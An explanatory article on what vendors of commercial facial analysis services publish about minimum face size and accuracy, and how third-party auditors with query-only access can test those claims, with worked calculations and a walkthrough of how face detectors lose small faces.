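# Vendor documentation of facial analysis services as evidence for third-party audits

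## What is a facial analysis service, and what does its vendor publish about it?

A facial analysis service is software, usually reached over the internet, that finds human faces in images and may also describe or match them. Amazon sells one called Rekognition through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft sells the Face API, the Chinese company Megvii sells Face++, and Google includes face detection in its Cloud Vision product. Customers build these services into their own programs. A bank can check a new client's selfie against the photo on an identity card, and a broadcaster can search its archive for images of a government minister.

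The services do up to three jobs. Face detection finds whether and where faces appear in an image, without identifying the people. Attribute analysis describes each detected face, such as the angle of the head or the presence of glasses. AWS's *DetectFaces*, a reference page for programmers, lists attributes that include age range, gender and emotions. Microsoft has retired gender and emotion analysis from general use. Face recognition compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. Google's product does not offer face recognition for ordinary individuals.

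The vendor keeps the model and the data behind it private. Outsiders who want to know whether a service works equally well for everyone must therefore rely on the results it returns and the documents its vendor publishes.

### One photograph, step by step

A customer's program sends an image file to the vendor's server and gets back structured text. Google Cloud's developer guide shows the response for one photograph in which the service found three faces. The response gives all positions in pixels, the small coloured squares that make up a digital image. Each face has a bounding box, the rectangle the service draws around it. The largest face's box is 834 pixels wide and 863 high, and the smallest face's is 267 by 286. Google also returns a second, looser box for each face, which measures 1,069 by 1,242 for the largest, so the size of a face depends on which box an auditor uses. AWS gives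 box sides as fractions of the image's dimensions, which an auditor has to convert to pixels. A width of 0.05 means 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide and 40 pixels in one 800 wide.

Another measure of face size is the interpupillary distance, the number of pixels between the centres of the two pupils. Google's response gives a position for each eye. In the largest face, the eyes are about 292 pixels apart horizontally and 12 vertically, so the distance is √(292² + 12²), or roughly 292 pixels. In the smallest, it is about 76 pixels. This distance shrinks when a person turns sideways, even if the head still takes up as much of the picture.

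The response also gives each detection a confidence score, a measure of how strongly the model's output indicates a face. The three scores are 0.93, 0.55 and 0.38. The smallest face has the lowest score, and the service also rates it as very likely blurred and likely underexposed.

AWS's service card for Rekognition describes four steps in matching faces. The software locates the face, crops it and turns it upright, converts the crop into a "face vector" (a list of numbers that represents the face), and compares that vector with another. The customer receives a similarity score from 0 to 100 but never the vectors. The customer decides whether two faces match by setting a threshold. AWS's *Comparing faces in images* explains that, by default, the service returns only matches scoring 80 or more.

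Detection is the first step, and Microsoft states in its transparency note that every other function of the Face API depends on it. If the detector misses a face, the service produces no crop, attributes or score for that face, and the response doesn't show that it was missed. Readers of Google's three-face example, for instance, can't tell whether the detector missed a fourth person at the back.

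Faces can also be missing from the results for other reasons. Google returns at most ten results unless the customer asks for more, and AWS returns the 100 largest faces, so an auditor who tests on crowd photographs could mistake these limits for a failure to detect faces. When a customer stores faces for later searches, Rekognition may detect a face but not store it. AWS's *IndexFaces* lists several reasons, including that the face is too small relative to the image, and the service does return a reason code in these cases. An optional quality filter can also remove faces before comparison, though AWS leaves it off by default.

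Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial recognition system on synthetic faces, from passport photos to simulated security-camera video. With the default minimum eye distance, the system failed on 22% of the images, mostly small faces in camera stills and video. Lowering that one setting reduced failures to 3.3%. Under the default, an evaluation that counted only the faces found would have left out most of the hard cases.

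Suppose a service misses 220 of 1,000 faces and assigns the right age group to 741 of the remaining 780. Its accuracy on detected faces is 95%, but its end-to-end accuracy, the share of all faces that it both detects and analyses correctly, is 74.1%. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could quote different accuracies for the same service.

### The measures

Recall is the share of the faces in an image that the service detects. If a photograph has four faces and the service finds three, recall is 75%. The service's response doesn't include the fourth face, so someone has to mark the faces by hand first to measure recall. Google paid human annotators to draw boxes around faces for part of the testing behind its model card, *Face Detection*.

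Two error rates describe recognition. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, so 3 acceptances in 1,000 such pairs make 0.3%. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects, so 20 rejections in 1,000 make 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other. Vendors sometimes publish the rates of correct results instead. AWS reports a "true match rate" (100% minus the false non-match rate) and a "true non-match rate" (100% minus the false match rate).

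A detection's confidence score concerns whether the box contains a face, while a similarity score concerns whose face it is. Vendors also define scores differently. AWS, in its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, describes the confidence score for an object label as the probability that the label is correct. Microsoft warns that a recognition score of 0.9 from its service does not mean a 90% chance of a match. An auditor who set both services to 0.9 would therefore not be applying the same standard to each.

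Training data are the images and labels from which the vendor built the model. A test set is a collection of images used to measure the model's performance. A developer might train on a million labelled photographs gathered from the web and test on 5,000 taken in a studio. The choice of test set can greatly change the result. When Geradts fixed the commercial system's false match rate at one in 1,000 for each type of image, its false non-match rate was 13.2% on clean everyday scenes, 17.1% on degraded camera stills and 44.0% on simulated video.

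The training and test collections should also be separate, since a model may do better on people who appear in its training data. Geradts left one open-source recogniser out of a comparison because people in the test set also appeared in the collection used to train it. Geradts could check for this overlap because the training collection was public. An auditor of a commercial service usually has no such collection to check.

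### What query access shows

A third-party audit is a test of a service by people who neither built it nor bought it for use. These auditors usually have what the auditing literature calls black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model or its training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Auditors choose their own inputs, so they can test situations that have not yet come up in use. They can also repeat a test after the developer changes the model's design. With a facial analysis service, an auditor can shrink a photograph in small steps and note the size at which detection stops, or send matched sets of portraits and compare recall between groups.

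Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately, including its input and output filters. Many of their examples concern language models, but the same problem arises with facial analysis. When a service returns no result for a face, the detector may have missed the face or a later filter may have discarded it, and the two causes need different fixes. They add that the result of an audit depends on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for it without fixing the underlying fault.

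Even an auditor who had the complete model would typically not have the images used to train it. Casper and colleagues distinguish access to the model's inner workings ("white-box") from access to information about how the developer built and deployed it ("outside-the-box"), and they put training data in the second group.

Query access comes with conditions. Microsoft lets customers use detection without registering and reserves recognition for approved customers and partners, so an outsider may be able to test detection but not recognition. AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, permit benchmarks as long as whoever publishes one discloses everything needed to repeat it. This adds little burden for auditors, since a careful audit would disclose that information anyway.

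Auditors use the vendor's documents to design a fair test, which requires knowing the accepted image sizes, default settings and intended uses, and to learn what they cannot find out by querying the service. They can test a stated minimum face size, the smallest face that the documents say a service can detect or should be given, but they mostly cannot test a statement about training data, so for that they depend far more on the vendor's word. Casper and colleagues count a model card as a form of outside-the-box access, though it provides much less information than full records of training and testing. According to *Access Denied* (2025), low access is also a large part of why people dispute audit methods.

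### The documents and their readers

A developer guide explains how to call the service and what kinds of image to send, and reference pages list each command. Both are for programmers. A page of frequently asked questions is for people still deciding whether to buy, and it mixes technical advice with prices and sales points.

A model card briefly describes one model's uses, limitations and measured performance, often broken down by type of image and group of people. Google's model card is for anyone who wants to know which images its detector will handle well or badly. The AWS service card gives similar information about a whole service. It is written for customers, and AWS tells them to test the service on their own material. Microsoft's transparency note is for people who build or run a system with the Face API, and Microsoft suggests that they share it with the people their system affects.

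The terms of service are a contract with the customer. AWS's terms require customers to comply with its current technical documentation, so advice in a developer guide may have contractual force, although it is unclear from the clause whether customers must follow recommendations.

Vendors do not write these documents for auditors, so they leave out details an auditor would need. For example, the AWS service card cites a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, and describes the images as sharp, well lit and unobstructed, but it does not name the dataset or give its size.

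### Limits, recommendations and performance claims

Vendors' sentences about what their services can do come in three kinds, and a test result bears on each differently.

A hard limit is a vendor's statement that its service will not work under certain conditions. For example, Microsoft states in *Face detection, attributes, and input data* that faces outside a given range of sizes "won't be detected". An auditor who measures faces as Microsoft does can refute this with one detected face outside the range. A missed face inside the range doesn't refute it, because the limit doesn't promise that those faces will be detected, and Microsoft warns on the same page that some faces above the minimum size may go undetected.

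A recommendation describes good practice, in phrases such as "for best results", so no single detected or missed face can count against it. A recommended face size, for instance, has to be tested by comparing recall at different sizes. If recall is the same just below the recommended size as above it, the advice has little basis, and if recall keeps climbing well beyond that size, the advice is too lenient. The wording can change from one kind of statement to another within a page. AWS's *Recommendations for camera setup (image and video)* first presents a face size as a condition that images have to meet, and a few lines later calls the same figure a "recommended minimum". Google warns in its model card that very small faces "might not be detected". That looks like a limit, but no single counterexample can refute a claim about what "might" happen, so it is safer to treat it as advice.

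A performance claim reports a measured result. Google, for example, reports gaps in recall of under 3% between groups defined by perceived skin tone, gender and age, on named test sets. The direct way to challenge such a figure is to repeat the measurement on the same images with the same version and settings. A worse result on other images may show that the claim has little relevance to the conditions that matter to the people affected, but it does not make the claim false. AWS acknowledges that match rates vary between datasets. Its broader statement that Rekognition "performs well across demographic attributes" is harder to test because AWS specifies neither a dataset nor a standard for "well".

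Very low error rates also take large samples to confirm. In the iBeta test, at a similarity threshold of 95, the worst-performing group had a false match rate of 0.00012%, or about 1.2 per million pairs. An auditor who tries 10,000 independent different-person pairs and sees no false match has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. Confirming the iBeta figure with the same confidence would take about 2.5 million pairs without a false match. Contradicting it could take far fewer pairs. If the true rate were 1.2 per million, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing even one false match in 10,000 pairs, so two or three, on images as clean as iBeta's, would be strong evidence against the claim.

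## What do vendors say about the smallest face their services can handle?

Vendors' figures for the smallest face their services can handle range from 32 to 200 pixels, partly because they measure different things. One figure is the size below which a service returns nothing, and another is the size at which the vendor expects good results. Some apply to photographs, some to video, and some to comparing two faces.

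Microsoft's guide to face detection gives 36 by 36 pixels as the smallest detectable face. Microsoft's *Face Detection Operations*, a reference page for programmers, gives the same figure and two larger ones. Google's only figure for the face itself is in its model card, while Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* gives a recommended size for the whole image. The Chinese companies Tencent and Huawei state their minimums in similar reference pages, Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace* and Huawei Cloud's *Face Detection*. The figure for Megvii's Face++ comes second-hand from *FacePlusPlus*, in which the outsourcing company Sutherland lists the service's image requirements for users of Sutherland's automation software.

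The table lists the statements as of December 2026, with sizes in pixels (px).

| Vendor | Statement | Limit or recommendation | Applies to | Date on page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 × 36 px in images up to 1920 × 1080, proportionally more above that | Limit | Detection in images | None |
| Microsoft | Newer model more accurate on "smaller faces (64x64 pixels)" | Recommendation of a model, not a minimum | Detection in images | None |
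| Microsoft | 200 × 200 px, with 100 px between the eyes | Recommendation | Matching | None |
| AWS | 5% of the image's shorter side | Recommendation | Faces and objects in images | None |
| AWS | Larger than 32 px, or about 1/30 of the shorter side at 1920 × 1080 | Limit, worded as a fact about training | Video | None |
| AWS | 50 × 50 px in images up to 1920 × 1080, more above that | Recommendation | Camera setup for matching | None |
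| Google | Faces with pupils under 10 px apart "might not be detected" | Warning, best read as a recommendation | Detection in images and video | None |
| Google Cloud | Image of 1600 × 1200 px | Recommendation | The whole image, for face detection | None |
| Tencent Cloud | 34 px by default, adjustable | Limit, set by the customer | Detection in images | 27 May 2026 |
| Huawei | Larger than 80 × 80 px | Limit | Detection in images | None |
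| Huawei | Larger than 120 × 120 px | Recommendation | Detection in images | None |
| Face++, from Sutherland | 150 × 150 px | Limit | Detection in images | None |

Only Tencent's page is dated. A vendor can change an undated page without showing that it has changed, so an auditor should save a copy on the day of the test. Microsoft's figures of 64 and 200 come from a copy of its reference page on a server outside its documentation site, so anyone relying on them should check the live page first.

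The limits in the table also differ in whether detecting a smaller face would disprove them. Microsoft predicts that its service will not detect faces below its limit, so a single such detection would disprove the prediction. Huawei instead tells customers that a face "must be greater than 80 x 80". If its service detects a 70-pixel face, that shows only that the service does not enforce the rule.

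### Amazon's figures for the same frame

In its FAQs, AWS advises that the smallest face should measure at least 5% of the image's shorter side, which is 54 pixels in a full-HD frame (1920 × 1080 pixels). A few paragraphs later, it says it trained the system to "recognize" faces larger than 32 pixels along the face's shorter side. It puts the resulting minimum for a full-HD frame at about 1/30 of the frame's shorter side, or 36 pixels. The 36 is probably the 32 after rounding, since 32 pixels is closer to 1/34 of 1,080. In its advice on camera setup, AWS recommends 50 by 50 pixels.

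These figures do not strictly contradict one another, because a service could find a 36-pixel face and still perform better at 54 pixels. They also apply to different inputs and tasks. The 5% rule covers any object or face in an image, while AWS wrote the 32-pixel answer about video. The 50-pixel figure is for matching, because AWS presents its camera advice as an addition to its recommendations for comparing faces. In the 32-pixel answer, "recognize" could mean finding a face or identifying its owner, but AWS does not mention identity there, so it probably means finding a face.

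At other resolutions the rules move apart.

| AWS rule | 640 × 480 | 1920 × 1080 | 6000 × 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shorter side | 24 px | 54 px | 200 px |
| Larger than 32 px | 32 px | 32 px (36 by AWS's fraction) | 32 px, if the rule extends this far |
| Camera advice | 50 px | 50 px | More than 50 px, by an unstated amount |

When an image's shorter side is under 640 pixels, the 5% rule allows faces smaller than the 32-pixel minimum AWS trained its system to find. In a 640 × 480 image, the rule requires only 24 pixels, while AWS tells users to expect worse results at this resolution from faces smaller than 48 pixels, a tenth of the shorter side. AWS accepts images as small as 80 pixels on each side, where 5% would be 4 pixels, too few to show a face. AWS probably did not write the rule with such small images in mind, since it recommends 640 × 480 or higher for best results.

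In a 24-megapixel photograph (6000 × 4000 pixels), the 5% rule requires a face more than six times as wide as the 32-pixel rule does. AWS's *Image specifications* explains that AWS resizes images internally, so the face's share of the frame may matter as well as its pixel count. But AWS does not say how the two rules relate.

Suppose an audit of full-HD photographs finds that Rekognition misses many 45-pixel faces. AWS could fairly object that these faces are smaller than both its 5% rule and its camera advice allow, and the auditor could fairly answer that they are well above 32 pixels. Reporting recall separately for faces of 54 pixels and above would keep at least that part of the result free of this dispute. An auditor should also record any minimum face size given on AWS's guidelines and quotas page, where a hard limit would most naturally appear.

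AWS's 50-pixel recommendation applies to the camera's native resolution, so an auditor cannot meet it by enlarging a 25-pixel face to 50 pixels. AWS also warns that an enlarged low-resolution image does not give the results needed for face search.

### Microsoft's 36, 64 and 200

Microsoft's three figures are easier to reconcile. The 36-pixel figure is the minimum for detection. Microsoft recommends 200 pixels for "optimal results" from the commands that compare faces, and adds that those faces should be frontal and clear. A 36-pixel face contains only about 3% as many pixels as a 200-pixel one. Between those sizes, the service may detect a face that Microsoft does not recommend for matching.

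The 64-pixel figure is harder to interpret. Microsoft offers three detection models and recommends the latest, detection_03, because it is more accurate on "smaller faces (64x64 pixels)" and on rotated ones. The improvement may extend down to 64 pixels, or 64 pixels may just be an example of a small face, but neither reading makes it a minimum. Microsoft does not give each model its own minimum, so the 36-pixel minimum seems to apply to all three. The default is still the oldest model, detection_01, which Microsoft recommends for faces that look nearly straight at the camera. An auditor who keeps the default is therefore not testing the model that the 64-pixel figure describes.

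Microsoft's sample response seems to conflict with the 200-pixel advice. The face's box is only 78 pixels wide, yet the service rates its quality for recognition as "high", the level Microsoft recommends for adding a person to a database. This is weak evidence, because the sample may be invented. It lists sunglasses and a probable mask but also marks the eyes and mouth as unobstructed. An auditor with access to the quality rating could check it on real faces about 80 pixels wide.

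### A minimum the customer can change

Tencent Cloud's customers can set the minimum face size by sending a value called MinFaceSize with each request, and the company states that smaller faces "will not be detected". The default is 34 pixels, and Tencent recommends going no lower. Its examples use 40.

Tencent lists an error message for a face that is smaller than MinFaceSize and has been "filtered out". The wording suggests that the detector can find smaller faces but a later step discards them. If so, the 34-pixel figure reflects Tencent's choice of filter as well as what its model can detect. An auditor can test this by lowering MinFaceSize and resubmitting the same small faces. The system that Geradts tested had a similar setting for eye distance, and its default accounted for most of the failures.

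Tencent's service also returns only the largest face in an image by default, which could distort such a test. Customers can request up to 120 faces, but with the default setting, a group photograph of 30 people would yield one face, and the service would appear to have missed every smaller one.

### From eye distance to box size

Google states its warning as a distance between pupils, while the other vendors give the dimensions of the face or its bounding box. Converting between the two requires the ratio of box width to pupil distance. Microsoft's advice on matching describes a 200-pixel face with 100 pixels between the eyes, which is a ratio of 2. At that ratio, Google's 10 pixels correspond to a box of about 20 pixels, a little over half of Microsoft's 36-pixel limit, so Google's detector would seem to detect much smaller faces than Microsoft's.

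The comparison depends on which example supplies the ratio of box width to eye distance. In Microsoft's sample response, the pupils are about 34.4 pixels apart and the box is 78 pixels wide, or 2.3 times that distance. At that ratio, Google's 10 pixels between the eyes corresponds to a box 23 pixels wide. Google's own boxes are wider relative to the eyes. In the three-face example from Google's developer guide, the largest face has eyes 292 pixels apart, an inner box 834 pixels wide and an outer box 1,069 pixels wide. Those ratios are about 2.9 and 3.7, so 10 pixels between the eyes corresponds to an inner box 29 pixels wide or an outer box 37 pixels wide.

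Google's warning may therefore start at a face size well below Microsoft's limit or close to it. The last three ratios each come from a single face and would change if the head were turned to the side, so none is a reliable constant. An auditor of Google's service can avoid the conversion because the service returns the position of each eye.

Google also publishes recall for six bands of face size, but it defines the bands by the share of the image that a face fills. The smallest band, "crowd", covers faces that fill less than 1% of the image. In a 1920 × 1080 image, 1% is 20,736 pixels, or a square 144 pixels wide. The band therefore combines faces 140 pixels wide with faces 30 pixels wide, and its recall cannot show where detection begins to fail. In a 6000 × 4000 photograph, the band includes faces up to 490 pixels wide. Recall ranges only from 0.91 to 0.94 across the bands, and Google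 reports the worst results for very large faces. It warns that faces filling more than 90% of the image's height or width might go undetected.

Google Cloud's recommended image size of 1600 × 1200 does not fix a face size, since a face in such an image could be 20 pixels wide or 1,000. Google Cloud says the distance between the eyes matters most but gives no number. It also advises customers to shrink large images where possible, which can take a face below the warning level in the model card. If a customer reduces a photograph from 6,000 pixels wide to 1,600, eyes that were 37 pixels apart end up just under 10 pixels apart, which is below that level.

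### Large photographs

Microsoft's minimum is "proportionally larger" in images above 1920 × 1080, but Microsoft does not say whether the proportion follows the image's width, height or area. For a 6000 × 4000 photograph, the three readings give:

- by width, 36 × 6000/1920 = 112.5, or about 113 pixels
- by area, 36 × √(24,000,000/2,073,600), or about 122 pixels
- by height, 36 × 4000/1080, or about 133 pixels.

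The readings agree only when the photograph has the same shape as a full-HD frame. A 3840 × 2160 image needs a 72-pixel face under any of them. The readings differ more for upright photographs. If the same photograph is turned on its side, it is 4,000 pixels wide and 6,000 high, and the minimum becomes 75 pixels by width, 200 by height and still 122 by area. Even an upright phone picture of 1080 × 1920, which has as many pixels as a full-HD frame, might need a face of 36 pixels or 64, depending on whether its extra height makes it count as a larger image.

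In the 6000 × 4000 photograph, a detected face refutes Microsoft's limit only if it is smaller than 113 pixels, because only those faces fall below the minimum on every reading. To show that the service misses faces it should be able to find, an auditor can safely use only faces larger than 133 pixels. Shrinking the photograph to fit within 1920 × 1080 makes it 1620 × 1080 and reduces a face 120 pixels wide to about 32. That face was above the minimum by width, but resizing puts it below 36 pixels, so shrinking the photograph does not resolve the ambiguity. Starting with images that are already within 1920 × 1080 in both dimensions avoids the problem.

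Other vendors cap the size of the image, which raises the effective minimum face size in the original photograph. Tencent Cloud accepts JPEG images up to 4,000 pixels on the long side, so a customer has to shrink this photograph by a third, and the 34-pixel default corresponds to 51 pixels in the original. Huawei requires images smaller than 4096 × 2160, so its 80-pixel limit corresponds to about 148 pixels in the original and its 120-pixel recommendation to about 222. Face++ accepts up to 4,096 pixels on each side, according to Sutherland, so its 150 pixels correspond to about 220. Tencent's default and Microsoft's limit are almost equal on full-HD images, at 34 and 36 pixels, but Microsoft's is more than twice as large on this photograph.

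### Tight and loose boxes

Two vendors that state the same minimum face size in the same unit may still mean faces of different sizes, because services draw the box around a face differently. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services on photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes. They found that Face++ draws tighter boxes than the other services and that Luxand, a smaller vendor, draws looser ones. For the matching tests, they kept each service's own crops because they assumed its matching model was trained on similar crops.

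The same minimum face size is stricter for a service that draws tight boxes. A tight box leaves out some of the forehead, ears or chin, so it has fewer pixels than a loose box around the same head. If two vendors both state a minimum of 50 pixels, and one service draws a 45-pixel box around a face while the other draws a 55-pixel box around the same face, the face is too small for the first service and large enough for the second. Knott and colleagues show the difference as a distribution of box sizes and give no conversion factor, so an auditor would have to measure the ratio by sending the same faces to each service.

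Measures of face size also differ in how they reduce a rectangle to one number. Knott and colleagues used the harmonic mean of width and height, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A box 40 pixels wide and 60 high therefore measures 48. AWS's 32-pixel rule uses the shortest side, so the same box measures 40. Under a 45-pixel minimum, the face would be large enough by the harmonic mean but too small by the shortest side. Face++ avoids this problem because its boxes are square.

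The face sizes used for the recall figures in Google's model card come from boxes that paid annotators drew around the whole head. These boxes may not match the ones the service returns.

None of the vendors in the table defines where on the head its minimum face size begins and ends. A short definition would be enough. *What defines the bounding box for the Minimum Required Face Size setting?*, from the face recognition vendor SAFR, describes a square running roughly from the chin to the top of the forehead and illustrates it with examples. An auditor could use a definition like that to measure faces by hand before sending them to the service. Otherwise, the only box that clearly follows the vendor's convention is the one the service returns, and it returns none for a face it misses, so the auditor has to estimate the size of the faces that matter most to the test.

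### The specifications in 2018

Before testing four services on computer-generated faces, McDuff and colleagues noted what Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ had published about face size (*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*, 2018). Their record helps show which statements have since changed.

Microsoft's range was already 36 to 4,096 pixels. Since then, Microsoft has raised the number of faces returned per image from 64 to 100 and released two more detection models, in May 2019 and February 2021. It describes both models as more accurate on small faces, but the stated minimum is still 36 pixels. That limit may come from a part of the system that the new models share, or Microsoft may not have revised the sentence, so the unchanged minimum is not evidence that detection of small faces has stayed the same.

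McDuff and colleagues found no stated minimum size or resolution for Google. Google's 10-pixel warning is in the model card, which is separate from the programming documentation, and Cloud Vision's image-size page still has no figure for the face. Someone who reads only the programming documentation could reach the same conclusion today.

IBM specified a minimum density of 32 × 32 pixels per inch, which does not determine how many pixels a face needs. If IBM meant an inch of the printed picture, a face printed one inch wide would need 32 pixels across, and a face printed half an inch wide would need 16. Changing the print size recorded in the file would also change the density without changing the pixels. If IBM meant an inch of the actual face, a face six inches wide would need 192 pixels across. IBM may have meant 32 × 32 pixels and added "per inch" by mistake, but an auditor could not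 hold the company to that guess.

McDuff and colleagues also say that face detection algorithms can often find faces as small as 36 × 36 pixels. Of the four vendors they examined, only Microsoft had published that figure.

The Face++ entry is the most doubtful. McDuff and colleagues recorded that Face++ could detect a face from 48 × 48 to 4096 × 4096 pixels, and that the face's height or width should be at least 1/48 of the image's shorter side. In Sutherland's list of requirements, the same range is the permitted size of the image. It appears between the accepted file formats and the maximum file size, and the 150-pixel minimum for the face is a separate entry. At least the upper figure, then, probably described the image in 2018 too.

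The lower figure is less certain, because Face++'s 48-pixel minimum may have applied to the face as well as the image. If it applied only to the image, the smallest allowed face was 1/48 of the image's shorter side, or 22.5 pixels in a full-HD frame. If it applied to both, the smallest allowed face in that frame was 48 pixels. Sutherland's undated list does not resolve this, because its 150-pixel minimum matches neither figure and probably comes from a later version of the requirements. An archived copy of Megvii's own 2018 documentation could settle the question. A 60-pixel face in a full-HD image was acceptable on either reading of the 2018 rules but is too small under the 150-pixel rule. Anyone who repeats a 2018 test of Face++ on the same images could therefore be sending faces that the vendor now excludes.

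## Why do detectors have a minimum face size, and how can an outsider measure it?

A face detector checks an image at a fixed set of positions and box sizes, and it tends to miss faces that are too small for the smallest boxes. The vendor's software can raise the minimum face size further by shrinking the image before the search or by discarding small detections afterwards. An auditor can measure the combined effect by sending images with faces of known size to the commercial service.

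### How a detector searches an image

Vendors rarely publish the design of their detectors. Google's model card does name the type, a "single shot multibox detector", which searches the whole image in one pass. *S³FD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a face detector that borrows from this type, in enough detail to follow step by step. The design is old and many newer detectors differ from it, but it shows clearly where detection fails for small faces.

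S³FD is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer summarises small patches of the one before, and the summaries form a grid that gets coarser from layer to layer. At the first layer that S³FD uses for detection, the grid has one cell for every 4 × 4 block of pixels, so a 640 × 640 image gives 160 × 160 = 25,600 cells. Each cell has a reference box, or anchor, 16 pixels square. For each anchor, the network calculates scores for "face" and "background", and four corrections that move and resize the box to fit the face. Five deeper layers do the same with wider spacing and larger anchors.

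| Spacing of cells | Anchor size | Width of the region that can affect one prediction | Anchors in a 640 × 640 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 px | 16 px | 48 px | 25,600 |
| 8 px | 32 px | 108 px | 6,400 |
| 16 px | 64 px | 228 px | 1,600 |
| 32 px | 128 px | 340 px | 400 |
| 64 px | 256 px | 468 px | 100 |
| 128 px | 512 px | 724 px | 25 |

In the first row, the region that can affect a prediction is three times as wide as the anchor, so hair, neck and shoulders can help the network find a 16-pixel face.

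### Why small faces get lost

A detection layer with widely spaced cells retains little information about a small face. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finest detection layers of two earlier general-purpose detectors had spacings of 8 and 16 pixels. A 16-pixel face covers a single cell at a spacing of 16, but 4 × 4 cells in S³FD's first detection layer.

Small faces also match fewer anchors during training. The training software decides which anchors count as a face by their overlap, which is the area that an anchor and the face's labelled box share, divided by the total area they cover. The usual rule gives each face its best anchor and adds any others with an overlap above 0.5. A 10-pixel face in the middle of a 16-pixel anchor has an overlap of 100/256, or 0.39, so it gets only its best anchor. Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.35, which helps this face but not an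 8-pixel one, whose overlap is at most 64/256, or 0.25. For faces that still had too few anchors, they added a second step that accepts overlaps down to 0.1.

The spacing between anchors also affects the overlap. With anchors every 4 pixels, a 16-pixel face is never more than 2 pixels from the nearest anchor horizontally or vertically, and the overlap is at least 0.62. With anchors of the same size every 16 pixels, the face can be 8 pixels off in both directions, which reduces the overlap to 0.14. *Seeing Small Faces from Robust Anchor's Perspective* (2018) tested ways to reduce the spacing. After the researchers halved it, the average overlap no longer depended on size for faces larger than 32 pixels.

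Searching for smaller faces also leads to more false detections. Three quarters of S³FD's anchors are 16-pixel anchors, and these cause most of its false detections. A vendor can suppress these false detections by discarding every small detection. Doubango's *Configuration options*, a reference page for the company's face analysis software, describes a filter that by default ignores faces under 16 pixels, because the detector may mistake other objects for very small faces.

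Detecting smaller faces also takes more computing time. SAFR's *Android Detection Preferences* warns that lowering the minimum face size greatly increases the load on the processor. The improvement in detection can be slight. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (Ömercikoğlu, Yönügül and Erdoğmuş, 2025) reports that lowering the minimum from 20 pixels to 12 in MTCNN, an older detector, raised the average time per image from 180 to 323 milliseconds but raised recall only from 24.4% to 24.9%.

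The sizes of the faces in the training images also limit what a detector can find. OpenCV's *YuNet*, a page about a small open-source detector, gives the detector's range as roughly 10 × 10 to 300 × 300 pixels "due to the training scheme". YuNet has this minimum even though it uses no anchors and predicts a box directly from each grid cell. In *YuNet*, Wu, Peng and Yu (2023) trained the model on different mixes of face sizes and tested it on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a public collection of labelled photographs. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed faces and false detections, ranged from 0.773 to 0.811 and tended to fall as the mix became less like the collection's own. A detector trained mostly on selfies might therefore do badly on crowds, even with a fine grid.

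The size of training faces can be ambiguous, because developers often resize training images. Zhang and colleagues cut square patches from each photograph, some as narrow as 0.3 of its shorter side, and resized them to 640 × 640 pixels. In a photograph with a shorter side of 1,000 pixels, the smallest patch is 300 pixels wide, and enlarging it turns a 15-pixel face into a 32-pixel one. AWS says it trained its system on faces larger than 32 pixels, but that could mean pixels in the original images or in the resized ones.

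Unless the service applies a filter, these causes make detection decline gradually, without a sharp cutoff. SAFR notes that with the minimum set to 80 pixels, its detector can still find faces as small as 60 × 60 pixels, but with less certainty.

### Resizing before the search

Many services shrink large images before searching them, which saves time. Google's model card explains that processing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If a model needs a face of m pixels, and the software shrinks the image's long side from L to L′, the smallest face it can detect in the original image is

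m × L / L′

Doubango's documentation shows the effect in an experiment. Doubango trained its detector on faces from 16 to 640 pixels, and the software resizes each image to a target size that customers can choose. The company tried three settings on a 2048 × 1150 pixel crowd selfie.

| Target size | Calculation | Smallest face in the original | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resizing | 16 × 2048/2048 | 16 px | 518 |
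| 640 px | 16 × 2048/640 | About 51 px | 88 |
| 3000 px | 16 × 2048/3000 | About 11 px | 647 |

Shrinking the image to 640 pixels, the default, removed 83% of the detections. The photograph and the model stayed the same, so the loss came from resizing. Enlarging the image to 3000 pixels added 129 detections. Enlargement adds no new detail, so if those detections are real faces, the original held enough information to find them, but the faces were too small for the model to detect.

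Recall cannot be calculated from these counts because Doubango does not give the number of faces in the photograph, and some of the extra detections may be false. The calculated limits assume that the target size applies to the image's long side, which the documentation does not specify. If it applies to the short side, the limit at a target size of 640 is about 29 pixels instead of 51.

Enlarging an image also lowers the maximum face size that can be detected. When the image is enlarged to 3000 pixels, a face more than 437 pixels wide in the original exceeds the model's 640-pixel limit. Doubango therefore recommends the 640 setting for identity checks, where faces are large, and no resizing for uses such as video surveillance, where people may be far away.

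Ömercikoğlu and colleagues used labelled faces to measure how resizing images affects detection. On the WIDER FACE validation images, a small detector called YOLOv11 had a recall of 58.7% at an input size of 640 pixels, 38.9% at 320 and 21.1% at 160. They list all three sizes among their training settings, so they probably retrained the model at each size. If so, retraining did not make up for the lost pixels.

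Some detectors resize every image to the same dimensions, so their minimum face size is a share of the image. In their model card for a Google phone detector, Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021) write that the detector resizes every image to 160 × 192 pixels and that the sides of a face's box should be at least 5% of the image's sides. The smallest suitable face is therefore 32 × 24 pixels in a 640 × 480 image but 200 × 150 in a 4000 × 3000 one, so a camera with more pixels does not help the detector find more distant faces.

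### What AWS's resizing statement reveals

Rekognition resizes images internally using "predefined ranges" that AWS does not disclose. AWS warns that results may therefore depend on the resolution of the submitted image. An auditor can infer that a face's size in pixels may differ between the submitted file and the model's input. If Rekognition misses a 60-pixel face in a very large photograph, the face may have been much smaller after resizing, so the miss does not show that the model fails on 60-pixel faces.

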